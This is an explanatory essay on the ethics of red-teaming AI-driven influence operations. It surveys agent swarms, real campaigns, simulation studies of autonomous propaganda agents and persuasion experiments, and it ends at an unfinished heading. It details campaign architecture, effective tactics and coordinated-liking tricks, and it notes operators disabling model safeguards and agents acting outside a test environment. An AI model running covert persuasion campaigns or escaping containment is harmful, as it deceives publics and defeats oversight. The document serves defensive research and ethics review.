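# Ethics and safeguards for red-teaming AI influence operations

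## What a test of an AI influence operation involves

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shift what a public believes or does while hiding who is behind it. This concealment distinguishes it from ordinary campaigning, such as a party buying an advertisement under its own name. An operation can consist entirely of true statements posted under invented identities. Governments run such operations, as do firms that sell them to clients.

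Red-teaming means imitating an adversary, with permission, to find weaknesses before a real adversary uses them. In computer security, the owner of a network hires people to break into it. Researchers who red-team influence operations build an imitation campaign, run it on an audience of some kind and measure what happens. A company can permit an attack on its own servers, but nobody can give permission on behalf of a public, and much of the ethical argument starts from this difference.

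The newest campaigns run on agents. A language model is a program that generates text in response to text. An agent is a language model given a goal, a memory and tools, such as a web browser or the login to a social media account, so that it chooses and carries out actions itself. An AI swarm is a group of agents with lasting identities that coordinate towards a shared goal and adapt to responses. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in the journal Science, give a stricter definition of the malicious kind. Its agents

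- keep persistent identities and memory;
- coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to human responses;
- operate with minimal human oversight;
- can deploy across several platforms.

Older botnets, which are networks of automated accounts, repeat messages from a fixed script. Platforms catch them because their accounts behave too much alike to be independent. AI agents that write in different voices and post at irregular hours don't show the similarity that platforms look for.

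### What a test leaves behind

To run a test, researchers first write personas (invented people for the agents to play), prompts that instruct each agent, and coordination code that assigns tasks and passes information between agents. They may also map who in the audience listens to whom and which groups hold which views. The test produces logs of every post and reply, which the researchers can use to rank the tactics by how well they worked.

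Real operators build much the same tools. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Its builders combined census and voter data to profile all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They ran about a thousand fake accounts on X, each with a warm-up period to make it look established, and built dashboards to count views. They presented the platform as a tool for countering disinformation.

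The ranking is probably what such operators most lack. The Malaysian dashboards counted views, which the operators' own accounts were meant to inflate and which do not show whether anyone changed their mind. A controlled test can measure that change, so it can also endanger people who took no part in it. Downstream harm is harm done by later uses of a study's findings or tools. Its size depends on uplift, which is how much a published finding or tool adds to what an adversary could already do.

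### Four settings and the people at risk in each

Tests differ most in their audience. The least realistic tests use a simulated population, a set of model-driven accounts that stand in for the human public on a copy of a social network. Researchers run the network once with the campaign and once without it (the baseline run), and measure the campaign's effect as the difference between the two. No human audience reads the posts, so there are no participants to deceive. People whose real profiles or posts were used to build the simulated accounts could still have their views exposed. As in every other setting, if someone copies the tool, the people they later target with it are also at risk.

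In a survey or chat experiment, volunteers state an opinion, read some messages or talk with an agent, and then state their opinion again. They can leave believing something false, so researchers owe them a debriefing that explains what was done to them and corrects any falsehood they were shown. If a volunteer has already repeated the falsehood to a friend, the debriefing won't reach that friend. Volunteers usually see the messages alone, whereas the swarms that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues fear work by making it look as if many strangers agree.

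In a test on a closed mock platform, researchers build a private imitation of a social network where volunteers and agents post side by side, perhaps for days. The volunteers know that they are in a study but may not know which accounts are agents. Besides false claims, they may face pressure from a manufactured majority, harassment by agents if the test includes it, and quarrels with one another. Screenshots of a fabricated story can also reach people outside the study. If the volunteers all come from one town or online group, that community has to deal with their quarrels after the study ends.

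A covert field test is an experiment on the public, run on a live platform without the subjects' knowledge, as when University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on Reddit. The participants have not consented, and researchers cannot debrief people they cannot identify. Bystanders read and answer the posts, and moderators spend time dealing with them. A community that discovers the test may start to suspect real members of being bots; Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that such mistakes add to the distrust. If the subject is political and a vote is near, the test can also harm an electorate, including voters who never saw a post but must live under the result.

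### Why researchers run these tests now

Until recently, fully automated influence campaigns were mostly a forecast. In September 2026, Frenkel, Tan and Volz reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that groups in Iran, China and Israel had deployed hundreds of AI agents on social media. Their sources were security researchers and US officials who spoke anonymously. The operators used Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify, and in most cases switched off the safeguards. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated the messaging. The officials said it was one of the first times that agents backed by Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. Investigators judged the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to be state-backed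 and traced two Israeli ones to private companies. Frenkel and colleagues described the campaigns as crude.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities and drew nearly 80,000 followers. They were probably the network that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, took down in August. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts in that network, and Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* reported about 79,400 Instagram followers. If the match is right, a few dozen accounts drew almost all of the followers. It is unknown how many of them believed anything they read.

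Three weeks after the Times report, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, an account of a Russian and an Iranian operation whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned. The Russian group controlled a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, under an invented leader named Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) noted that these employees, rather than a model, produced much of what the centre published. The operators fabricated some material, including an audio clip in which a supposed water company employee warned that the Bolivian government was about to cut off water to La Paz. But NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) relayed OpenAI's finding that AI fakes were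 a minority of the workload. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in some of them took credit for events they had not caused.

The Iranian operators relied more on the model. They invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish articles, and placed almost a hundred of them in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets.

OpenAI grades such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. A campaign scores 1 if it stays within one community or platform, and 2 if it appears on several platforms without spreading to authentic communities. It scores 6 if it provokes a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence. None of the five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) scored above 2. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says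 Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reported that the Russian operation of October 2026 scored 5 and the Iranian one 4, the first that OpenAI had rated as high-impact. The evidence for these ratings was that fact-checkers and governments had felt obliged to respond.

These scores measure how far a story travelled, not whether it persuaded anyone. An official denial, for example, shows only that a rumour reached officials. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, where 1% of users saw 70% of the content.

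A paper of October 2026 seems at first to contradict the Times. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks in Africa, find "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. Much turns on what counts as a swarm. They arrange AI-enabled campaigns on a ladder of four levels:

1. People use models to write, translate or vary their messages.
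2. Many synthetic personas push one line, but people still direct them.
3. Agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets, and coordinate with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate objectives and keep it going through their own feedback loops.

The authors call the top level speculative, and they expect hybrids of people and machines to come before full autonomy.

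Both operations in OpenAI's account belong near the bottom of this ladder because people ran them and used a model for particular jobs. A campaign does not rank higher just because it needs little supervision. Anthropic found one man in rural Bangladesh whose script produced fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, with a second script to queue the videos on YouTube. The operation ran almost unattended, but it followed a set formula and had no group of agents to coordinate. The campaigns in the Times are harder to place. Agents that open accounts and coordinate their own messaging go beyond personas directed by people, but there is less evidence that these agents adjusted to their audiences. Meta described automated systems that can "adapt" content but gave no details.

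The accounts are compatible, because agents can now run a crude campaign from end to end, but nobody has shown a swarm in the full sense working at scale. The most automated campaigns were not the ones known to have spread furthest. OpenAI gave its highest rating to an operation with a human staff and old-fashioned forgeries, while Anthropic gave the elaborate Malaysian platform a 2.

That comparison is incomplete because OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor only their own services. An operator who runs an open model on private hardware leaves no record with any developer. The campaigns most likely to be autonomous are therefore also the hardest to observe, so a lack of clear evidence of them is only weakly reassuring.

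Defenders cannot inspect an adversary's agents, so Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that simulation "may be the only reliable window" into how swarms behave. Agents released into a copy of a platform, with its network of contacts, posting rhythms and recommendation system, leave traces that engineers can use to recalibrate detectors. Such traces matter because the wording of a post often reveals little about whether it is part of an operation. In Meta's work against scams, patterns of coordination, structural anomalies and tips from partners exposed networks that content analysis alone would have missed, according to the company's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

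### The questions that divide researchers

IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, was one of the Israeli companies in the Times investigation, and it said it had been running a test. US officials held that it had used AI agents to comment on Israel's coming national election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, called the work "defensive research and testing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents* (2026). By Sellek's account, the firm bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and the agents' comments did little to boost engagement. If that is true, the officials had found a covert field test on voters in the months before an election, and the Israelis who came across the comments had no way to tell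 it from a real influence operation.

Researchers with better credentials than IntelEye's also disagree about these matters, including where to test. Testing on a simulated population avoids exposing the public, but the results may not hold outside the simulation (low external validity).

There is also disagreement about who should approve a test. Universities have ethics boards that review research on people before it starts (called institutional review boards, or IRBs, in the United States). A private firm may not have one, and a board set up to protect participants may not consider harm to voters or to anyone later harmed by a copy of the tool.

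Researchers also dispute what to publish. Full release lets other scientists check the work and defenders use it, but it gives propagandists the same files. Two compromises come from other fields. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers first tell those who can fix a flaw, then tell the public after an agreed period. Under tiered access, they release the harmless parts of a study to everyone and the risky parts only to vetted applicants.

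## The case for testing only on simulated populations

The most cautious position is that no member of the public should ever see a test campaign. If the audience is simulated, researchers don't need to get consent or debrief anyone, and no real vote depends on the result.

People who build these simulations also consider them a better research tool than live platforms. Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* that nobody can rerun a real campaign with a larger budget or a new defence to see what would have changed. In a simulation, researchers can hold the network and the audience fixed and change one thing at a time.

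In a simulation, researchers can also count how many of a campaign's messages a detector catches, because they wrote the campaign and know which messages belong to it. On a real platform, they often have to rely on lists of suspended accounts, which leave out whatever the platform missed. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) describes a simulated version of the messaging service Telegram, built partly to avoid this problem.

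Another argument for simulation is that it lets defenders prepare before attacks happen. Schroeder and colleagues wrote in their Science article that detectors must anticipate tactics that nobody has used yet, and that repeated simulated attacks could show the limits of a swarm's persuasive power. Jonas Kunst, a communication professor who co-led that article, made the same case in the CXOTalk interview *How AI Swarms Weaponize Disinformation*. He wants defenders to rehearse attacks on an election period in a "safe, isolated sandbox" before anyone tries them for real. He considers real data a poor substitute because platforms guard their data or charge heavily for it.

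Few of these researchers would forbid every other kind of test. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used 13,835 simulated users to test ways of getting people to engage with news. They treat simulation as a cheap way to sort ideas before a trial on people, partly because large trials can do unintended harm, and they hold that agents can supplement human experiments without replacing them. An argument for testing only on simulated populations must also claim that what a human trial would teach about influence operations isn't worth the harm, and whether that is true depends on how much researchers can learn without testing on people.

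### How IO Factory works

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, describe a system that runs a whole influence campaign inside a simulated platform, from studying the audience to a final evaluation. The platform has accounts, followers, posts, likes and feeds. Three kinds of agents take part:

- Civilians are the ordinary users, and they form the audience. Each has an invented persona, an account and a place in the network of followers.
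- Operators run the campaign's public accounts. They can post, comment, react, follow and search, and they receive private instructions.
- The manager has no public account. It receives summaries of how the campaign is going and sends instructions to the operators.

Before a run, the researchers decide which opinion the campaign should change and in which direction. The manager and the operators then choose the individual actions, according to Olejnik's own account in TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*.

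The campaign passes through ten phases. First, the operators study the population, draft narratives and establish their accounts without posting any campaign material. Then they publish the material, relay it through other accounts, join civilians' conversations and amplify what is already circulating. They then withdraw while the population absorbs the posts. Finally, the manager reviews the results and either returns the campaign to an earlier phase or ends it.

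A single post can change a civilian's opinion only by passing through a chain of steps:

1. An operator proposes a post. The program checks that the operator's role and the current phase allow it, and publishes it.
2. A feed, a search or another discovery rule makes the post visible to a civilian.
3. If the civilian encounters the post there, and the encounter meets criteria that the researchers have set, the program records an exposure.
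4. A language model acting as a judge rates the post. It estimates whether the post is relevant to the opinion in question, which way it points and how persuasive it is, and gives its confidence in that reading.
5. A formula converts the ratings into a change in the civilian's opinion, which may be zero.

Each opinion, such as trust in public institutions, is a number from 0 to 10. Without its subscripts, the formula for the change is

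$$\Delta = p \cdot \tau \cdot u \cdot r \cdot \lambda \cdot d \cdot \gamma$$

In this formula, $p$ is the judged persuasiveness of the post, $\tau$ is the civilian's trust in its source, and $u$ is a weight for how readily the civilian changes their mind. The repetition weight $r$ shrinks each time the civilian sees the same post again, down to a fixed minimum. The rate $\lambda$ sets how fast this opinion moves, $d$ is the direction the post pushes it, and $\gamma$ is the judge's confidence. The program adds $\Delta$ to the old value and keeps the result between 0 and 10. Because the factors multiply, a post from a source the civilian does not trust at all has no effect, however persuasive it is.

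Civilians also talk among themselves, and their opinions can drift without any campaign. For every active run there is therefore a baseline run with the same civilians, platform and rules but no operators or manager. The researchers report the difference as the directional lift:

$$L = q\left[(\bar{x}^{\,\text{active}}_{\text{end}} - \bar{x}^{\,\text{active}}_{\text{start}}) - (\bar{x}^{\,\text{baseline}}_{\text{end}} - \bar{x}^{\,\text{baseline}}_{\text{start}})\right]$$

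The average civilian opinion is $\bar{x}$, and $q$ is 1 if the campaign is trying to raise it and −1 if it is trying to lower it. Suppose a campaign tries to lower trust in public institutions, and trust falls by 0.40 points with the campaign and by 0.10 without it. The campaign's lift is then 0.30. A positive lift always means that opinion moved further in the intended direction than it would have without the campaign.

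The main experiments used 10,000 simulated civilians, added 1,000 operators in the active runs, and repeated each comparison in 13 matched pairs of runs. All the agents used Gemma 4 31B, an open model. In one set of runs, the campaign tried to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, with lifts of 0.130 and 0.132. In a separate set, it tried to lower trust in public institutions, with a lift of 0.336. All three results were statistically significant (p < 0.001), which is possible with 13 pairs only if nearly every pair moved in the intended direction. A further run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the system could work at that size.

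### What the lifts measure

These changes are small. An increase of 0.13 is about 1.3% of the scale's length, and 0.336 is about 3.4%. The simulation had one operator for every ten civilians, and about half of the civilians had some recorded interaction with an operator.

The size of a lift also depends on numbers that the researchers chose. For example, if persuasiveness is 0.5, trust is 0.4, the rate $\lambda$ is 0.1, confidence is 0.8, and everything else is 1 (all invented values), one exposure moves the civilian by 0.016 points. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles that to 0.032 and would roughly double the lift, even if every agent made the same posts. The lift therefore partly reflects an assumption about how persuadable people are.

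The same goes, to a lesser degree, for the direction. Unless trust in a source can be negative, which Olejnik and colleagues don't suggest, a post either shifts its reader toward the view it promotes or has no effect. Some real people react against propaganda and hold their original views more firmly. The formula doesn't allow for that reaction, so a campaign that gets enough relevant posts in front of civilians is almost bound to show a positive lift.

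Thirteen pairs show that the simulator gives a stable answer, but they do not test $\lambda$, and more runs would not either. The larger figure for public institutions also does not show that people lose trust in their institutions more easily than they gain trust in Russia. In the institutions runs, 90.4% of the processed exposures changed an opinion, compared with 33.5% for Russia and 29.3% for insects, and the two designs differed in content and in the number of aims. Olejnik and colleagues therefore interpret the two designs separately.

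The researchers acknowledge this, writing that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". They also see an advantage in a fixed formula, because other teams can read and change its assumptions about persuasion. The newsletter makes a stronger claim, that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign". The experiments support that claim better than they support any claim about persuasion, at least for a simulated platform. Agents using an open model carried a long campaign through all its stages without step-by-step direction, and this result doesn't depend on the formula.

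Simulations appeal to defenders mainly because they record what happens. An analyst can trace a change in opinion back to the exposures and posts behind it, then alter a feed or a moderation rule and run the campaign again. So far this potential is mostly unrealized. The published experiments compare a campaign with no campaign, and Olejnik and colleagues leave moderation, counter-campaigns and other defences to future work.

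Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested defences in a simulated Telegram, where every detector they tried failed because the ordinary posts were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones. When they planted campaigns in real Telegram data instead, a detector based on similarity of meaning found the loud campaigns but missed the quiet ones.

### Coordination and tactics in two smaller simulations

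IO Factory leaves open how much of a campaign's coordination has to come from above. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Southern California (USC) and the University of Naples, examined this with only 50 agents. Ten were operators and 40 were ordinary users, half of whom leaned towards the campaign's politics and half against. The operators had to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The candidate was fictitious, according to the USC announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026).

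The researchers compared three levels of coordination. At the loosest level, operators knew the goal but not who else was working towards it. At the middle level, they also knew their teammates. At the tightest, they met every five rounds to review results and propose tactics, which a separate agent merged into a joint plan. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Average over three runs | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
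|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of original posts carrying the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Diversity of the operators' audience (higher is broader) | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

Knowing one's teammates had as much effect on the first measure as holding meetings. Ordinary users re-shared more as coordination rose, but the audience did not become more diverse, and comments per post stayed at about 0.33. Orlando and colleagues did not measure belief, so it is unclear whether the campaign convinced these users. They note that an agent can use a hashtag without endorsing the cause.

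An inconsistency in the paper complicates the finding about teammates. According to the main text, no agent received explicit guidelines on coordination, but according to an appendix, the prompt for the middle version added "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the operators had been asked for some of the teamwork that looks spontaneous. The sample is also small, with three runs of one model and ten operators, although Ballon reports consistent results from a later version with 500 agents.

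In the study, operators' posts were much more alike than those of ordinary users (a similarity of about 0.9 versus 0.6), and pairs of operators re-shared the same posts far more often. A platform could look for both patterns without deciding whether any single post is propaganda.

Buitrago López and colleagues, at the University of Murcia in Spain, studied which tactics work and how many accounts each tactic needs. They used 1,000 agents, with hostile accounts making up 0, 4, 6, 8, 15, 30 or 45% of them, and ran each setting five times with different random seeds (starting values for a program's random choices). Their agents have less freedom than those in the other two studies because programmed rules determine when an agent reads, posts or replies. A language model writes the text and, for two of the tactics, analyses the discussion.

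The tactics gave quite different results:

- Releasing a new narrative took numbers. It reached more than 80% of ordinary agents once hostile accounts made up 30% of the network. At low densities it mainly slowed a decline in agreement that was happening anyway.
- Amplifying an already popular narrative typically reached more than 80% of agents at every density. Belief in the narrative was already rising in the baseline run, and the campaign added little.
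- Replying to a popular narrative with counter-messages reached over 90% of agents in four of five runs with only 4% hostile accounts, or 40 in all. Agreement with the narrative rose in the baseline run but fell at every density of hostile accounts.

Buitrago López and colleagues measured belief with a language model instead of a preset formula. They gave the model each agent's persona and the posts that the agent had read, and asked how far the agent believed the narrative, once before the campaign and four times during it. This method still relies on an assumption about persuadability, but the assumption is now inside the model, where it is harder to inspect than Olejnik's $\lambda$.

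The ranking of the tactics is also uncertain, as the authors acknowledge, because each tactic was tested on a different subject. The new narrative was about immigration, the amplified one was about China, Europe and the United States, and the counter-messages were about the Russia–Ukraine war. Replying may have done best partly because of the replies' subject. The simulated network also had no moderation or recommendation system, and agents saw only posts from accounts they followed.

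### Whether simulation avoids ethical problems

Orlando and colleagues declare in their ethical statement that they used only simulated agents and synthetic data, with no human subjects or personally identifiable information. *From Script to Stage* (2025), a paper on automating the design of social simulations, similarly argues that there can be no privacy violations because the data are public and there are no human subjects.

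The USC study's methods complicate the case for testing only on simulated populations. The 40 ordinary agents took their preferences and political affiliations from real Twitter users, through a dataset of tweets about the 2020 US election. Each agent's prompt included a name and a background summary derived from that dataset, and the paper doesn't state whether the names were real. The agents' posts were synthetic, but the users' public tweeting did not amount to consent for researchers to sort them by political side and have a machine simulate their response to propaganda.

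The harm here was probably slight, because there were only 40 profiles and the team ran an open model on its own computing system, so it did not have to send the profiles to an outside company. More accurate simulations would raise greater concern, because a simulation that could predict how an identifiable person would respond to a message could be used to target that person.

Other teams have taken more care, or at least described more of it. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a study that builds simulated respondents from existing survey data, used only locally hosted models to keep those data from leaking, and includes a warning against profiling people from a few demographic facts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis modelled public Telegram channels, stored nothing about individual subscribers, and withheld the message texts when they released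 their data. But their 195 channels included those of Al Jazeera English and the Israel Defense Forces, so even this design can have a model imitate a real newsroom or army during a war. The Murcia team avoided this problem by inventing personas to match general demographics.

Another objection is that simulations leave some people out. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites an argument by Agnew and colleagues that replacing research participants with models conflicts with the values of representation and inclusion. A model also reflects only the attitudes from the time its training data was produced. In red-teaming, the danger is that a defence works for the groups a model portrays well and fails for the rest. *OdysSim* (2026), a project to build models that imitate human behaviour, acknowledges that its data over-represent English-language sources and Western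 cultures.

Neither the Murcia paper nor the IO Factory paper has an ethics statement. Olejnik and colleagues come closest to one when they recommend comparing their results with real observations "where such comparison is ethical and possible". Buitrago López and colleagues say their results point to the risks of similar operations on real platforms. Both teams may well have discussed the ethics at length, but a reader cannot tell whether anyone outside each team reviewed the work.

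They would mainly have had to discuss downstream harm, which simulation does nothing to prevent. The OdysSim team points out that the fidelity that makes simulated people useful for testing also makes them useful for manipulation. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, who worked on both the Science article and IO Factory, told CXOTalk that a colleague had programmed simulations that can run "from within your bedroom". A propagandist could rehearse a campaign on one just as a defender can. The Murcia results already suggest that a propagandist should join busy discussions instead of starting new ones. Nobody knows whether this holds outside the simulation, so the results may not help propagandists at all. But results too unrealistic to help a propagandist choose a tactic are also a weak basis for choosing a defence against it.

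This trade-off is less severe for research on detection. To recognise a swarm, defenders need to know how its agents behave towards one another, and they can learn that without measuring which messages change minds. The USC team left belief out of its study and still found patterns that a platform could look for. However, it released its code, which could still help attackers.

### Real countries and live controversies

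Researchers can simulate influence campaigns about real or invented subjects. Olejnik writes in TechLetters that his team based its campaigns on documented operations, which have used stories about edible insects, promoted Russia and attacked trust in democratic institutions. Using real subjects lets researchers compare the simulated campaign with records of actual ones. It also gives the simulated civilians something to draw on, since language models are trained on a great deal of what people say about Russia, for example. But each run produces propaganda about a live dispute, which anyone who obtained the logs could post the same day.

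The University of New South Wales used a simulated population instead, in a competition for students. *Inside the cyber competition that trains students* (Mackey-Laws, 2025) describes how more than 75 teams from 18 Australian universities built bots to sway an election in an invented Pacific nation. The organisers filled a closed platform of their own with thousands of AI-generated citizens, politicians and journalists. In four weeks the teams moved the result by almost two percentage points.

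Testing in an invented setting keeps the content from being reused, because a smear against a fictional candidate has no real target. The techniques are easier to carry over. For example, teams found that outrage drew more engagement than praise, and one team pushed its posts to the top of the trending page by having 39 bots like whatever a fortieth had written.

Using a real subject seems justified when the research question is about it, for example whether a detector can catch known pro-Russian narratives. IO Factory's reported experiments had a more general aim. According to Olejnik, the team chose its cases to see whether one operation could pursue several changes at once and in either direction. Invented causes would probably have been enough to test this.

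### Containment

All of this assumes that the campaign stays inside the simulation. In these three studies, the agents had few ways to act outside it. The programs let them choose from a short list of actions, such as posting, commenting or following, and carried out each choice on the simulated network. None of the papers describes giving the agents a web browser or a login to a real platform. If an agent had written a message to a real politician, the program would have stored it in a database without sending it.

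That protection weakens as researchers make their operators more realistic, because real operators' agents can browse the web and open accounts. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation acted outside their test environment. A team that gives its agents general tools should therefore have a plan in case the agents use those tools in ways nobody intended.

The simplest precaution is to keep live accounts out of the project. An agent cannot use a password or access key for a real platform if none is stored on the machines. The machines should also have no open connection to the internet. This is practical with open models, which a team can run on isolated hardware. Both the USC and IO Factory teams used open models, but neither reports whether it cut the connection. The Murcia team generated its text with Google's Gemini through an online service, so its simulation needed an internet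 connection. Such a team can block every address except the one it needs.

Researchers also need a rule for stopping a run when something goes wrong. IO Factory limits how many times a campaign can return to an earlier phase, and the USC runs ended after 50 rounds, but these limits only keep runs from continuing indefinitely. None of the three papers describes a safety rule, which would name the events that end a run at once, such as an attempt to reach an outside address or the appearance of a private person's details in a post, and say who has the authority to end it.

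IO Factory is strongest on logging. It records each action and links it to the exposures and changes of opinion that followed, so a reviewer could check afterwards what the agents did. The log also holds every campaign message with its measured effect, so it is the file a propagandist would most want. The team should keep it on the isolated machines with everything else, and decide before the first run who may read it and when to delete it.

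## The case for testing only on people who have agreed

Some researchers accept tests on people as long as everyone involved has agreed to take part. Their main argument is that a simulation cannot show what changes a person's mind. The IO Factory team had to choose a number for how quickly its simulated civilians change their opinions, whereas an experiment on volunteers can measure how quickly real people change theirs. These researchers think that consent, a right to leave and a debriefing make the risk to volunteers acceptable.

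The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) argues that manipulation succeeds only if a person actually changes their view, so a test on simulated users is only as good as the simulation. In the study's own data, the model used manipulative techniques more often in computer-generated dialogues than in conversations with real participants. Appeals to fear and guilt were also associated with less change of opinion. This is only a correlation, but a designer who assumed that such appeals work would have built the opposite into a simulation.

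### OpenAI's test on old Reddit posts

In the mildest kind of test, people judge arguments addressed to somebody else. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI took existing posts from the forum and had its models write replies, which it never published there. Human evaluators then rated how persuasive these replies and human-written ones were. In its January 2025 system card for o3-mini, OpenAI placed that model and two others between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human replies.

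When the forum's moderators protested against the University of Zurich's experiment in April 2025, they cited this test as the ethical alternative. It avoids most of the harm because nobody tried to change an unsuspecting person's mind, but the people who wrote the posts had not agreed to have their writing used this way.

Evaluators' ratings of arguments are a weaker measure of persuasion, because an evaluator can call an argument persuasive without being moved by it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), participants rated the arguments of a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory as stronger than those of a chatbot refuting one (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5), yet the two chatbots changed belief by about the same amount.

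### Conversations with volunteers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale. Most then talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them, and everyone rated the statement again. The effect is the difference in final ratings between the participants a model tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

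The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, while giving it personal information about the participant added less than a point. The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce the least accurate claims.

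Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages clearly beat a generic one, so the advantage of conversation may depend on how researchers set it up.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments during real election campaigns. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 elections. Participants talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris model moved likely Donald Trump voters nearly four points out of 100 towards Kamala Harris (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions*), while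 the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters only about 1.5 points towards Trump. Among all participants, intended votes rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris after conversations with the pro-Harris model, and by 1.4 for Trump after conversations with the pro-Trump model. In Canada, the rises were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. The Poilievre figure fell to 2.5 when the researchers told the model to avoid facts.

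To find out how much of the American effect lasted, Lin and colleagues questioned 84% of the participants again more than a month later and fitted this equation:

$$t_2 - t_0 = b_0 + b_1(t_1 - t_0) + b_2 t_0$$

Here $t_0$ is a person's preference before the conversation, $t_1$ the preference just after it and $t_2$ the preference at the follow-up. $b_1$ would be 1 if the whole change lasted and 0 if none of it did. The result was 0.34, or about a third of the change. This method follows individuals, so it has more statistical power than comparing the two groups at the follow-up, but it could mistake other lasting changes in a person's views for the effect of the conversation. The simpler comparison of the groups gave a similar figure, 26%, but could not rule out zero.

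Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure actions as well as opinions. Their 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India either talked with a model that had a hidden goal or read cards that favoured the same side. On public policy, the model was better than the cards at changing opinions and getting people to agree to sign a petition, but not at getting them to donate part of their bonus. Instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies containing manipulative techniques from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it significantly more persuasive on policy. Results from India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so British or American findings may not apply elsewhere.

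Costello and colleagues tested outright falsehoods in four experiments. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the rise to 4.6 points.

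In the last experiment, participants also drafted a social media post about the theory and estimated how likely they were to share it. Three newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but the share of participants willing to post in favour of the theory rose by less than 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. If the pattern holds outside the experiment, a campaign could change what people believe without getting them to spread it.

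*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, four of them world champions.

*Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) treats the findings of Lin, Hackenburg and their colleagues as practical options for people running influence operations. That inference is reasonable for the wording of messages, but less so for swarms, which work by making a view look popular among people. In these experiments, one chatbot talked with one person, who usually knew it was a chatbot.

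### Closed mock platforms

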